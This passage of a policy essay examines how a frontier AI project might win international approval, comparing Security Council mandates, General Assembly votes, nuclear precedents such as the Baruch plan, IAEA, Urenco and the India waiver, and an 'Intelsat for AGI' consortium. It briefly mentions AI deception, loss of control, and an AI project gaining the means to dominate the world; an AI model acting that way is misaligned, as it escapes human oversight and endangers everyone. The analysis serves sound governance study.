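|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a datacenter | Unlawful, unless the attacker has a valid claim of self-defense | A weaker claim of self-defense |
| Cyberattack that destroys the power supply | Probably a use of force for France, the UK and the US; China and Russia are more guarded | No need to argue about thresholds |
| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Disputed | A clear prohibition |
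| Spying on the project | No general prohibition | Nothing, unless the text mentions it |
| Refusing to sell it chips | Generally lawful, subject to trade agreements | Nothing, if the text leaves it out |

The duty would therefore add the most protection against quiet sabotage, which is also the threat rivals can make most credibly. But sabotage is also where a breach is hardest to prove. Security Council Report explains that investigators may trace an operation to a particular network and still not know who ordered it. States also hesitate to accuse each other publicly without strong evidence.

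### A model resolution

As an illustration, suppose the rivals had negotiated terms for a project in one country and wanted the Council to approve it. A short resolution under Chapter VII might do five things. The Council has no such draft before it.

1. Endorse the named project on the terms in an annex.
2. Decide that no state shall damage, disable or tamper with the project by any means, or help others to do so.
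3. Decide that the host state shall admit international inspectors to the project's sites and records.
4. Create a committee of the Council to receive the inspectors' reports every three months.
5. End the mandate after two years unless the Council votes to renew it.

The endorsement has no legal force, only the political value that Claude and Thompson describe. Because a bare endorsement is the easiest text to agree on, a Council under pressure to produce something might stop there. The owner could then advertise the Council's approval while its rivals remained as free to sabotage the project as before.

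Most of the difficulty lies in the duty not to interfere. The word "interfere" could cover export controls, sanctions or hiring away the project's engineers, and no American government would accept a resolution that obliged it to sell chips to a Chinese project. The sketch therefore covers only damage, disabling and tampering. The drafters would also have to say what happens if the project violates its terms. If the duty continues regardless, rivals give up their main means of pressure, but if it lapses after a violation, each rival will want to judge for itself whether one has occurred.

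Enforcement would depend on which state broke the mandate. If a middle-sized power sabotaged the project, the Council could impose sanctions on it. If China, Russia or the United States did so, that state would still be breaching a legal duty, but it could veto any Council response. The legal protection would therefore be weakest against the states most able to cause damage. With them, the owner would have to rely on whatever reasons they had for letting the resolution pass.

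Mandatory inspection would bring a more definite gain, because the owner would be legally obliged to give access that it could otherwise refuse or withdraw. But the Council would first have to find inspectors. For nuclear programs it can use the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no counterpart for AI, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council lacks even structured access to technical advice on AI risks. If the host were a permanent member, it could also expel the inspectors and veto the Council's response.

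The reporting committee would add less, though its regular reports would at least give a worried government some information before it acted. Such committees normally work by consensus, so a member friendly to the project's owner could delay an awkward finding. The Council would do better to have the inspectors send their reports directly to all its members.

Whether a mandate expires determines who can use the veto. Revoking a mandate with no end date takes a new resolution, which the project's owner or an ally can veto. If the mandate expires, renewing it takes a new resolution, so a dissatisfied rival can end it by waiting and vetoing the renewal, without proving any violation. Expiry would thus address part of the commitment problem while the project was still vulnerable.

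The owner would be investing for many years under a mandate that needed renewal every two years. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the renewal, and a rival might demand a new concession each time. Resolution 2231, on the Iran nuclear deal, addressed a related problem with snapback, a clause that automatically restores earlier restrictions unless the Council votes to stop it.

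### Pledges and general duties in the nuclear record

The Council has protected a named facility only after it was attacked. In resolution 487, it called on Israel not to repeat its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor. The closest models for promises made in advance are two resolutions on security assurances, in which nuclear powers made pledges to states without nuclear weapons.

In June 1968, as governments prepared to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many of those that would renounce nuclear weapons under it wanted protection in return. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom declared that they would seek immediate Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. The Council voted ten to none, with France, India and three others abstaining, to adopt resolution 255, which welcomed this intention but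 did not make it an obligation. Any help would also have had to go through the Council, where the most likely aggressors could veto it.

Resolution 984 of April 1995 is closer to an exemption. By then all five permanent members had issued statements promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's promise was unconditional, while the other four made an exception for an attack on them or their allies by a state acting with a nuclear power. The Council unanimously took note of the statements "with appreciation". A month later the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, though many non-nuclear states kept asking for assurances in a binding treaty.

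An AI project could receive pledges in the same way. Each rival would publicly pledge to leave the project alone, and the Council would take note. This would take less negotiation than a binding duty, and each government could write its own exceptions. Those exceptions might be the most useful part, because the project's owner would at least learn where each rival's limit lay. Russia, for example, might reserve the right to act if the project began an intelligence recursion without inspectors present. The analogy is weak in one respect, because powerful states' pledges in 1968 and 1995 reassured weaker states that had given up a weapon, whereas an AI pledge would protect a state acquiring something its rivals feared.

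*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) is a model for imposing binding duties on every state. The Council adopted it to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. All states must refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek such weapons, pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control the relevant materials. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that the Council could impose these duties because it had declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace.

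These duties are in the first three operative paragraphs, which use the wording "all states shall", as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, points out. The later paragraphs carry only political weight. The Council set up a committee of all its members for no longer than two years and asked states for a first report within six months. It also specified that the resolution did not alter existing treaties on these weapons. Most of the model resolution's provisions therefore have precedents, and a clause like the one against supporting non-state actors could stop a government from letting private hackers attack the project on its behalf.

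Resolution 1540 forbade help to terrorists, whom none of the five permanent members wished to defend, so they gave up very little by adopting it. A duty not to sabotage an AI project would restrict their own intelligence services for the benefit of a competitor. According to the Acronym Institute, even resolution 1540 left distrust after the final text had met many of the objections, perhaps because states disliked the process more than the outcome.

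### The case for the Council and the case against

The three states most likely to threaten a foreign AI project each hold a veto on the Security Council, so a mandate can pass only if none of them blocks it. This is useful to the project's owner, because a vote in favor shows that a state finds the terms tolerable. The Council can also act quickly. It adopted resolution 1373, on terrorism, seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its decisions bind all UN members without the years of ratification that a treaty can take.

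An abstention is weaker evidence of support than a vote in favor. In 2011 China and Russia abstained on resolution 1973, which authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and afterwards they complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow the government. A state that abstained on an AI mandate might likewise later feel that the project's owner had exceeded it.

The main practical objection is deadlock. Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today’s Challenges*, counts 323 vetoes in the Council's history:

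| Permanent member | Vetoes |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 159 |
| United States | 93 |
| United Kingdom | 32 |
| China | 21 |
| France | 18 |

Henry Huiyao Wang, head of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, adds that the count understates the problem, because governments often drop or weaken a draft once they hear privately that it will be vetoed. An AI mandate would be particularly vulnerable to this, since a permanent member could block it over an unrelated dispute or demand concessions in return for its vote.

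The Council's membership is a further weakness. Its size has not changed since 1965, and Wang argues that it no longer reflects the distribution of power. India, for example, has nuclear weapons but no permanent seat. States outside the Council would have to obey a non-interference duty that they had no vote on. Wang would give all G20 members permanent associate seats, and would let two-thirds of the enlarged Council together with two-thirds of the General Assembly override a single veto. But all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter, and these changes would reduce their power. The override would also defeat the purpose of an AI mandate, because a project approved over Russia's veto would still face Russia's deterrent threats.

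A more serious problem is that the likely owners of a frontier project, the United States and China, are both permanent members. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or on regional efforts at settlement. The model resolution falls under Chapter VII, so the owner could vote on its own mandate and later veto a finding that it had broken the terms. Rivals could reasonably conclude that the Council can approve such a project but not police it. If they want a body that can stop the work, they will have to write it into the terms in the annex and give it powers that do not require another Council vote.

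### The Council's record on AI

The Council has discussed AI since 2023 but has decided nothing about its development. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024. South Korea convened the first open debate, in which states outside the Council could also speak, on September 24, 2025. Members also met informally in December 2023 on disinformation and in April 2025 on how AI could serve peace and security.

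Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before the debate, found broad agreement that AI brings both benefits and dangers, but disagreement over whether the Council should address it. In the debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came close to the subject of deterrent threats. He warned that advanced AI could give a few companies or countries a global strategic advantage, and said that countries that did not trust each other would need technology to verify any agreement.

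The permanent members differed on international governance of AI. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the US delegate, said his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed that the United States had taken a different tone when it hosted the previous debate less than a year earlier. Russia maintained its view that the Council would be duplicating work done elsewhere. China's delegate called for a consensus on global AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. That position is more favorable to an international decision, but it does not commit China to accepting one from the Council.

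By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement in October 2024 that promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically but created no duties. Estonia had sounded out members on a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2021 but gave up, partly because they disagreed over how international law applies. On December 31, 2025, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that they promised to follow AI's implications for peace but took no position on how to govern it.

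The most recent meeting, on September 2, 2026, was an informal dialogue about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports no outcome from it, and judges that the permanent members are too far apart to agree even on a new subsidiary body or agenda item for AI. A mandate for a frontier project would require far more agreement. Washington and Beijing have since begun to discuss AI directly, and if they settled on terms, the Council could adopt a text within days. The Council's record suggests that it is more likely to formalize such a deal than to negotiate one.

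### The General Assembly as an alternative

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 if all members vote. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but its resolutions do not bind states except on internal matters such as the budget. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling, though in practice the two bodies have long worked on the same crises at the same time.

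A General Assembly vote could endorse a project and urge states to leave it alone, but could not oblige them to. Its strength would be the breadth of its support. In the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power over everyone else. Approval from governments with that complaint would show that the project's terms offered them something, and would make it harder for a rival to claim that an attack served the rest of the world.

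Supporters of the Assembly can point to the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France, both permanent members, had joined Israel in attacking Egypt and had vetoed action in the Council. The Assembly took over under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which allows it to recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council. It then created the first UN peacekeeping force. Wang treats this as proof that the UN can get around deadlock. But the force relied on consent, and Britain and France withdrew under heavy financial pressure from the United States. If the Assembly approved an AI project against the wishes of Washington or Beijing, it could not rely on a comparable power to apply such pressure, and its vote would not make the opposing government less afraid of the project.

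The General Assembly has built two institutions for AI, but neither can approve a project. In August 2025 it set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel's preliminary report, which UN News (2026) describes as an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, is meant to give governments shared evidence.

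The panel would have to change considerably before it could even advise on one. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said it has no working group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or surpass humans across diverse cognitive tasks (quoted in Glenn 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides from May). He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. In June the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "on its own", so it may have gone somewhat further than he expected.

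Jerome Glenn chaired a different group of experts, whose report came out on May 28, 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly had convened it. This council has an official-sounding name but no power to decide anything for the UN. It consists of former presidents of the Assembly, and dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The experts asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four measures there:

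- an observatory to track progress and give early warnings
- an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible

Certification is the closest to authorization. An international finding that a system was under control would ease the fear of an accident but not the fear of domination, and it would not oblige anyone to leave the project alone. A year after the report, Glenn still listed the special session as something for member states to request.

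The Assembly might do more by supporting a Council mandate than by trying to replace one. If a large majority had already welcomed a project's terms, a permanent member that vetoed the mandate would have to defend its vote publicly against most of the world, because since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days. Russia, however, has faced such debates over Ukraine and has kept using its veto.

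## Nuclear programs approved or run by international bodies

Governments that distrusted each other's nuclear work have tried several times to make that work acceptable through bodies other than the Security Council. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear operations. Later, more modest arrangements included inspection of national programs, enrichment plants with several owners, and a trade exemption for India. Each offered approval for work that someone had reason to fear, so they are the best available evidence of how approval affects a rival.

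### International ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee to plan the control of atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, chaired it with David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote the plan. They did not believe a ban on bombs would work, even with inspectors, because inspection could not remove the rivalry between nations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they argued that nations would be tempted to cheat on a ban if they could still run reactors capable of making bomb material and were restrained only by good faith and policing.

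The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep research reactors and power stations, which would use "denatured" fuel that the consultants thought unsuitable for bombs.

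Exclusive ownership would make cheating easy to recognize. Inspectors who found a national plant for making bomb material would not have to determine its purpose, because any such plant would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its own plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions, and other countries would still have plants they could use to respond. This partly solves the commitment problem, because one government breaking its promise would not upset the balance between countries.

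The United States adopted the plan with important changes. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, presented it on June 14, 1946, to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), concentrates on punishment, and the offenses it lists include seizing the Authority's plants, deliberately interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its license. Baruch thus combined an approved project with prohibitions on sabotaging it and competing with it. This combination is closer to what an authorized frontier AI project would need than any later nuclear arrangement.

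Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations for lessons about AI, consider the veto strategically irrelevant and Baruch's focus on it a fixation. They cite Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, who pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by war. War was the only sanction that mattered against a great power, and a voting rule could not make the threat of war more believable.

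### The order of steps

The timetable was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was working. The Authority's first task would be to survey and control raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory before the United States gave up anything comparable. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that because the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The report also recognizes that the sequence might determine whether other nations accepted the plan.

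Wallace thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining strength was that the Americans did not know how far its science had advanced or what uranium deposits it had. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have to disclose both immediately, and Washington would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process halfway and lose very little.

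Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on June 19 by proposing the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. For the United States, this meant disarming before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. On July 24, Gromyko rejected both the proposed authority and the exclusion of the veto, according to *Russia Rejects Plan*, a press report in Papers Past.

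The Commission approved a report based on the American proposals on December 30, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable that evening, the Australian delegation to the United Nations listed Gromyko's three main objections: that the report did not place control within the Security Council system, that its veto provisions amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

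Gromyko expanded on these objections in the UN Security Council on February 14, 1947, complaining that the United States was still producing bombs during the talks and using them to pressure other nations (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He was more flexible about inspection than his earlier rejection suggests, saying that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority as long as sanctions remained subject to the veto. By then the plan already had no real prospect of adoption, according to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

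A fairer timetable would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files that show him approving a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But a scientific adviser had already warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so Stalin may have cared mainly about appearances. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides, because one thorough enough for Washington would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

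An AI leader that offered to share control only after safeguards were working would face a similar objection. Its rival would have to reveal its own chips and datacenters while the leader's advantage kept growing, and could not be sure the leader would ever share control.

### A right to peaceful use under inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a much less ambitious proposal that President Eisenhower made to the UN in December 1953. Governments approved its Statute in October 1956, and this time the Soviet Union joined. The Agency promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that the help it gives is not used for military purposes, but it does not own the world's nuclear plants.

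Under Article XI of the IAEA's Statute, a government may ask the Agency for materials or other help with a specific project. Before approving the project, the Agency's Board of Governors must consider whether it is useful, technically feasible and safe. Article XII lets the Agency examine the plant's design, demand records and send in inspectors. In 1959, for instance, Japan obtained three tonnes of Canadian uranium through the Agency for a research reactor. But most governments preferred to buy reactors and fuel directly from a supplier country, so approving projects remained a minor part of the Agency's work and inspection became its main role.

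The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly expanded the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV recognizes every member's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided it complies with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. Members therefore don't need an international body's approval for each new reactor or enrichment plant. They have accepted peaceful nuclear work in advance, on condition that inspectors can monitor it. They still disagree about whether the right includes enrichment, most bitterly over Iran's program.

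Rivals receive information under this system, and they can calculate quite precisely what it is worth. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 4 percent for reactor fuel or 90 percent for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To split F kilograms of uranium into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

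P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F) SWU, where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. That corresponds to about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium.

| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb's worth | Time in a plant with a capacity of 120,000 SWU a year |
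|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (waste at 0.3 percent) | about 5,400 SWU | 16 days |
| Reactor fuel at 4 percent (waste at 0.7 percent) | about 1,400 SWU | 4 days |

A plant of that size produces roughly the fuel for one large power reactor. The times leave out rearranging the machines, so the real ones would be longer, but the comparison holds. Making reactor fuel completes about three quarters of the work of making bomb material, so a state can come close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Inspectors can assure a rival that nobody has diverted material so far, but they can't rule out diversion next month.

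Even so, inspection has helped calm some rivals. Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in the 1980s outside full international safeguards. Their presidents then invited each other to visit the once-secret plants, and in 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each had direct access to the plants that worried it, which was more than an international body's certificate would have provided. But conditions were favorable, because both countries had returned to civilian rule and neither was preparing to fight the other.

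### Urenco and shared enrichment

Several governments can also own an enrichment plant together, so that none controls it alone. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to do this in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. Their company, Urenco, enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must decide unanimously on sensitive matters, including transfers of the technology. International inspectors also check the plants.

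The three partners received fuel and a share of the business, and each could closely observe the others' work. This oversight mattered most for West Germany, because many governments, especially the Soviet one, feared a German bomb. If Germans had tried to divert uranium from a joint plant, their Dutch and British colleagues might have discovered it. The first commercial plants were also outside Germany, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and the company did not open its German plant at Gronau until 1985.

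The Soviet Union had no seat on the joint committee and no veto over Urenco. The arrangement may have reassured it somewhat, but so may West Germany's signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and the American troops stationed in the country, so it is hard to tell how much Urenco contributed. Urenco more clearly reassured its own members than the Soviet Union. The company is still in business and also has a plant in New Mexico.

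Partners can own a nuclear project jointly without all having access to its technology. Urenco supplied centrifuges to the New Mexico plant as "black boxes" that the American operators could run but not open or copy. Eurodif, a consortium that France founded in the 1970s, was stricter from the beginning, entitling its foreign investors to enriched uranium while France kept the technology. Such restrictions prevent a partner from leaving with the means to build its own plant, but they also make the partner dependent on the technology's owner for continued supplies.

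Urenco's early years show why such restrictions seemed necessary. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the plant at Almelo and in 1974 translated German centrifuge designs. At the end of 1975 he took drawings and lists of suppliers to Pakistan, where he led the program that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

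Khan didn't need to steal any uranium, so the inspectors' accounts would have balanced. He worked for a subcontractor, not for any of the three governments, but the joint project had given him access to the partners' most sensitive designs. The committee that represented the partners could not get them back. National projects leak too. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, which he had joined with the British team. But a consortium has to protect its secrets in several countries, and a leak may harm states that had no say in the consortium, such as India, which now faces a nuclear-armed Pakistan.

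### The India waiver

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule that buyers must have safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The group had formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and it agreed on the rule in 1992. The rule excluded India because the country had a weapons program and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Varadarajan (2008), reporting for *The Hindu*, saw the exemption as a sign of how attractive India's growing economy had become to foreign suppliers.

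President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had begun the process with a joint statement in July 2005. The US Congress passed a law to permit the trade in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civilian facilities on August 1, 2008. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which decides by consensus, still objected. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reports that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised concerns at a meeting on August 22. Almost half of the members proposed changes, about 50 in all. The group nevertheless adopted the waiver by consensus on September 6, with China taking part, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

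India's side of the bargain, as *India NSG Exemption* (2008) sets it out, consisted of voluntary commitments:

- to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards
- to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access
- not to pass on enrichment and reprocessing technology
- to bring its export controls into line with the group's rules

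The waiver did not explicitly mention the most contentious issue, a future Indian nuclear test. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the text instead incorporated a statement in which India's foreign minister reaffirmed the country's commitment to non-proliferation. Members would also tell each other about their transfers to India at every plenary meeting. The Embassy of India published a government statement that called the result a "clean waiver".

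The members reached consensus partly by postponing an argument. Some wanted to ban sales to India of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can produce bomb material. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States talked them out of it, helped by the expectation that the group would soon limit such sales to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. The group adopted that condition in 2011. Members of an international body may likewise approve an AI project unanimously because they expect to settle the difficult part later, and the project's owner may not learn of their objections until then.

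The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India opened trade but did little for security. India could buy reactors and fuel abroad while its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. Pakistan, the state with the most to fear from those plants, was not a member of the group and received nothing. If anything, the waiver made it more suspicious. Pakistan argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs, and from 2009 it blocked negotiations at the UN's disarmament conference on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

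China could have blocked the waiver but did not. It later went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, saying an earlier agreement covered them. This looks similar to the old European practice of compensation that Fearon describes, although Chinese officials did not present it that way. To reassure Pakistan, the suppliers would have needed to include India's military program in the terms, and India would then almost certainly have refused.

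### Where the comparison with AI fails

Only the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans covered approval of the most dangerous activity, because the Authority they proposed would have conducted the research on explosives. The IAEA, Urenco and the suppliers' waiver concern civilian work that stops short of a bomb. Superintelligence would not have such a convenient stopping point, since the abilities that made it useful for research and planning could also help its owner dominate others. The nuclear arrangements that survived are therefore a better guide to approving ordinary datacenters than to approving a supervised intelligence recursion.

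Inspectors of an enrichment plant can also weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and calculate how far it is from bomb grade. The separative work needed for a bomb's worth of material has not changed since 1970, although better centrifuges now do it more cheaply. In AI, the computing power needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, and nobody has a formula for how far an approved model is from a dangerous one. Tests reveal some of what a model can do, but further training or a new way of using it may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

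Copying is another problem. Removing uranium from a plant leaves a shortfall in its accounts, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, leaves the original in place. After Khan stole designs, Pakistan needed years to build and run the centrifuges. Someone who stole a finished model would need only suitable chips, and could retrain it for purposes the authorizing body had forbidden. In 1946 there was hope that denatured fuel could be distributed safely, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing of that kind turned out to be technically impossible. Training away a model's dangerous abilities might also fail as a safeguard, because someone who holds the weights can try to train those abilities back in.

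Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programs. AI already has great economic value across many industries, so restricting it would cost more than restricting uranium did in the 1940s. A nuclear power gains little from further bombs once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being an advantage. The diplomats of 1946 also knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, while governments may have to decide how to control AI before any comparable demonstration of what it can do.

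Chips and datacenters are closer to the nuclear case, since inspectors can count them and measure their electricity use. But inspectors cannot determine from a count whether the chips are serving a hospital or training a forbidden system.

The planners of 1946 expected to need years to build a balanced set of plants around the world, and the United States would have kept its lead in the meantime. The partners in an AI project could each receive a full copy of a finished model within hours. With enough chips to run it, they would be much less exposed to domination by the host. But every additional copy would have to be guarded against theft and misuse, and a rival that feared an accident would have more sites to worry about.

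## Treaty organizations and joint consortia: who joins and what they get

Governments could also create a new AI organization by treaty and choose its members and powers. It might approve projects that others run, much as the IAEA was meant to do for reactors under its Statute, or run a project itself, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done.

An organization that only approves projects can set terms, send inspectors and withdraw its approval, but a single government or company keeps the engineers, the chips and the finished system's weights. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, works in roughly this way. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the Authority as an attempt to prevent conflict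 over seabed mining before anyone could do it. The Authority failed to get the United States to join. An AI body without the United States would have no authority over one of the two most likely owners of a frontier project.

An organization that runs the project also holds the AI system, which gives its members more control but creates a new power for nonmembers to worry about. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the project's governing board would by default have final authority over its AI systems. If those systems then improved fast enough, the project could acquire the means to dominate the world. A state with a real say on the board might accept that, but a state without one could fear the board as much as it would a foreign government.

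### Whether the main rival is a member

Rival states can build something difficult together. The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. But they don't expect a fusion reactor to let one member conquer the others, so they never had to overcome that fear, as the members of an AI consortium would.

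If China were a full partner in an American project, or the United States in a Chinese one, the joining rival would have less reason to attack it. Its engineers would see the work, its government could object to a dangerous step, and an attack would destroy something it partly owned. But the rival would also gain knowledge that the other partners could not take back if it left, just as Urenco's partners could not take back the centrifuge designs that Khan stole.

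A consortium of allies avoids handing secrets to the main rival, but the excluded state may see it as just a larger national project. The allies add money, talent and chips, and most of them already have defense treaties with the state that owns the project. They might restrain that state, and a Chinese leader could reasonably doubt that the Netherlands or New Zealand would vote for a war. But the owner might be able to use AI to dominate other countries without going to war or needing the allies' votes, and the allies would negotiate safeguards mainly to protect themselves.

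In the model of the rival's choice, a benefit of 90 was just enough to prevent an attack, with the left side at 9.5 against a cost of 10. Suppose a consortium of allies offers the excluded rival that much, but its pooled resources give it a bigger lead and raise the chance of hostile use from 10 to 12 percent. The left side then rises to 20.4, and the rival attacks despite the benefit.

An allied project might still escape attack if it spreads its datacenters over several countries, because the rival would have to hit more sites and anger more governments. With the starting values, the rival does not attack if its chance of success is below about 12 percent. This exemption is fragile because it depends on the rival being unable to stop the project, which gives the rival a strong motive to strike before the sites are ready.

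### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an allied consortium in unusual detail, including a draft treaty. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI first, then superintelligence.

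The name comes from Intelsat, a consortium that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide system of communications satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing (Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Members put in capital and paid for what they used. They received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all inventions and technical data. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

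The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. The United States kept the talks away from the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviets would delay them there, and in 1971 the Soviets launched a competing system, Intersputnik, which remained small. The case is good evidence that a leading country will share control with allies when it expects to gain from doing so. But it is almost no evidence of how a frightened rival behaves, because the Soviets' long-distance traffic was mostly domestic and they had little reason to feel threatened by Intelsat.

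Forethought proposes nine founders for the AI version. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because its absence makes Chinese participation more likely. It could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but wants to encourage China to join later.

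Countries that stay out could still be "in good standing" if they do not train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the consortium's permission and do not carry out cyberattacks or other aggression against its members. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. Member states accept the same limit, so the consortium would approve other people's projects as well as run its own. The ban on aggression also obliges outside countries not to interfere with the project, since any that sabotaged it would lose their benefits.

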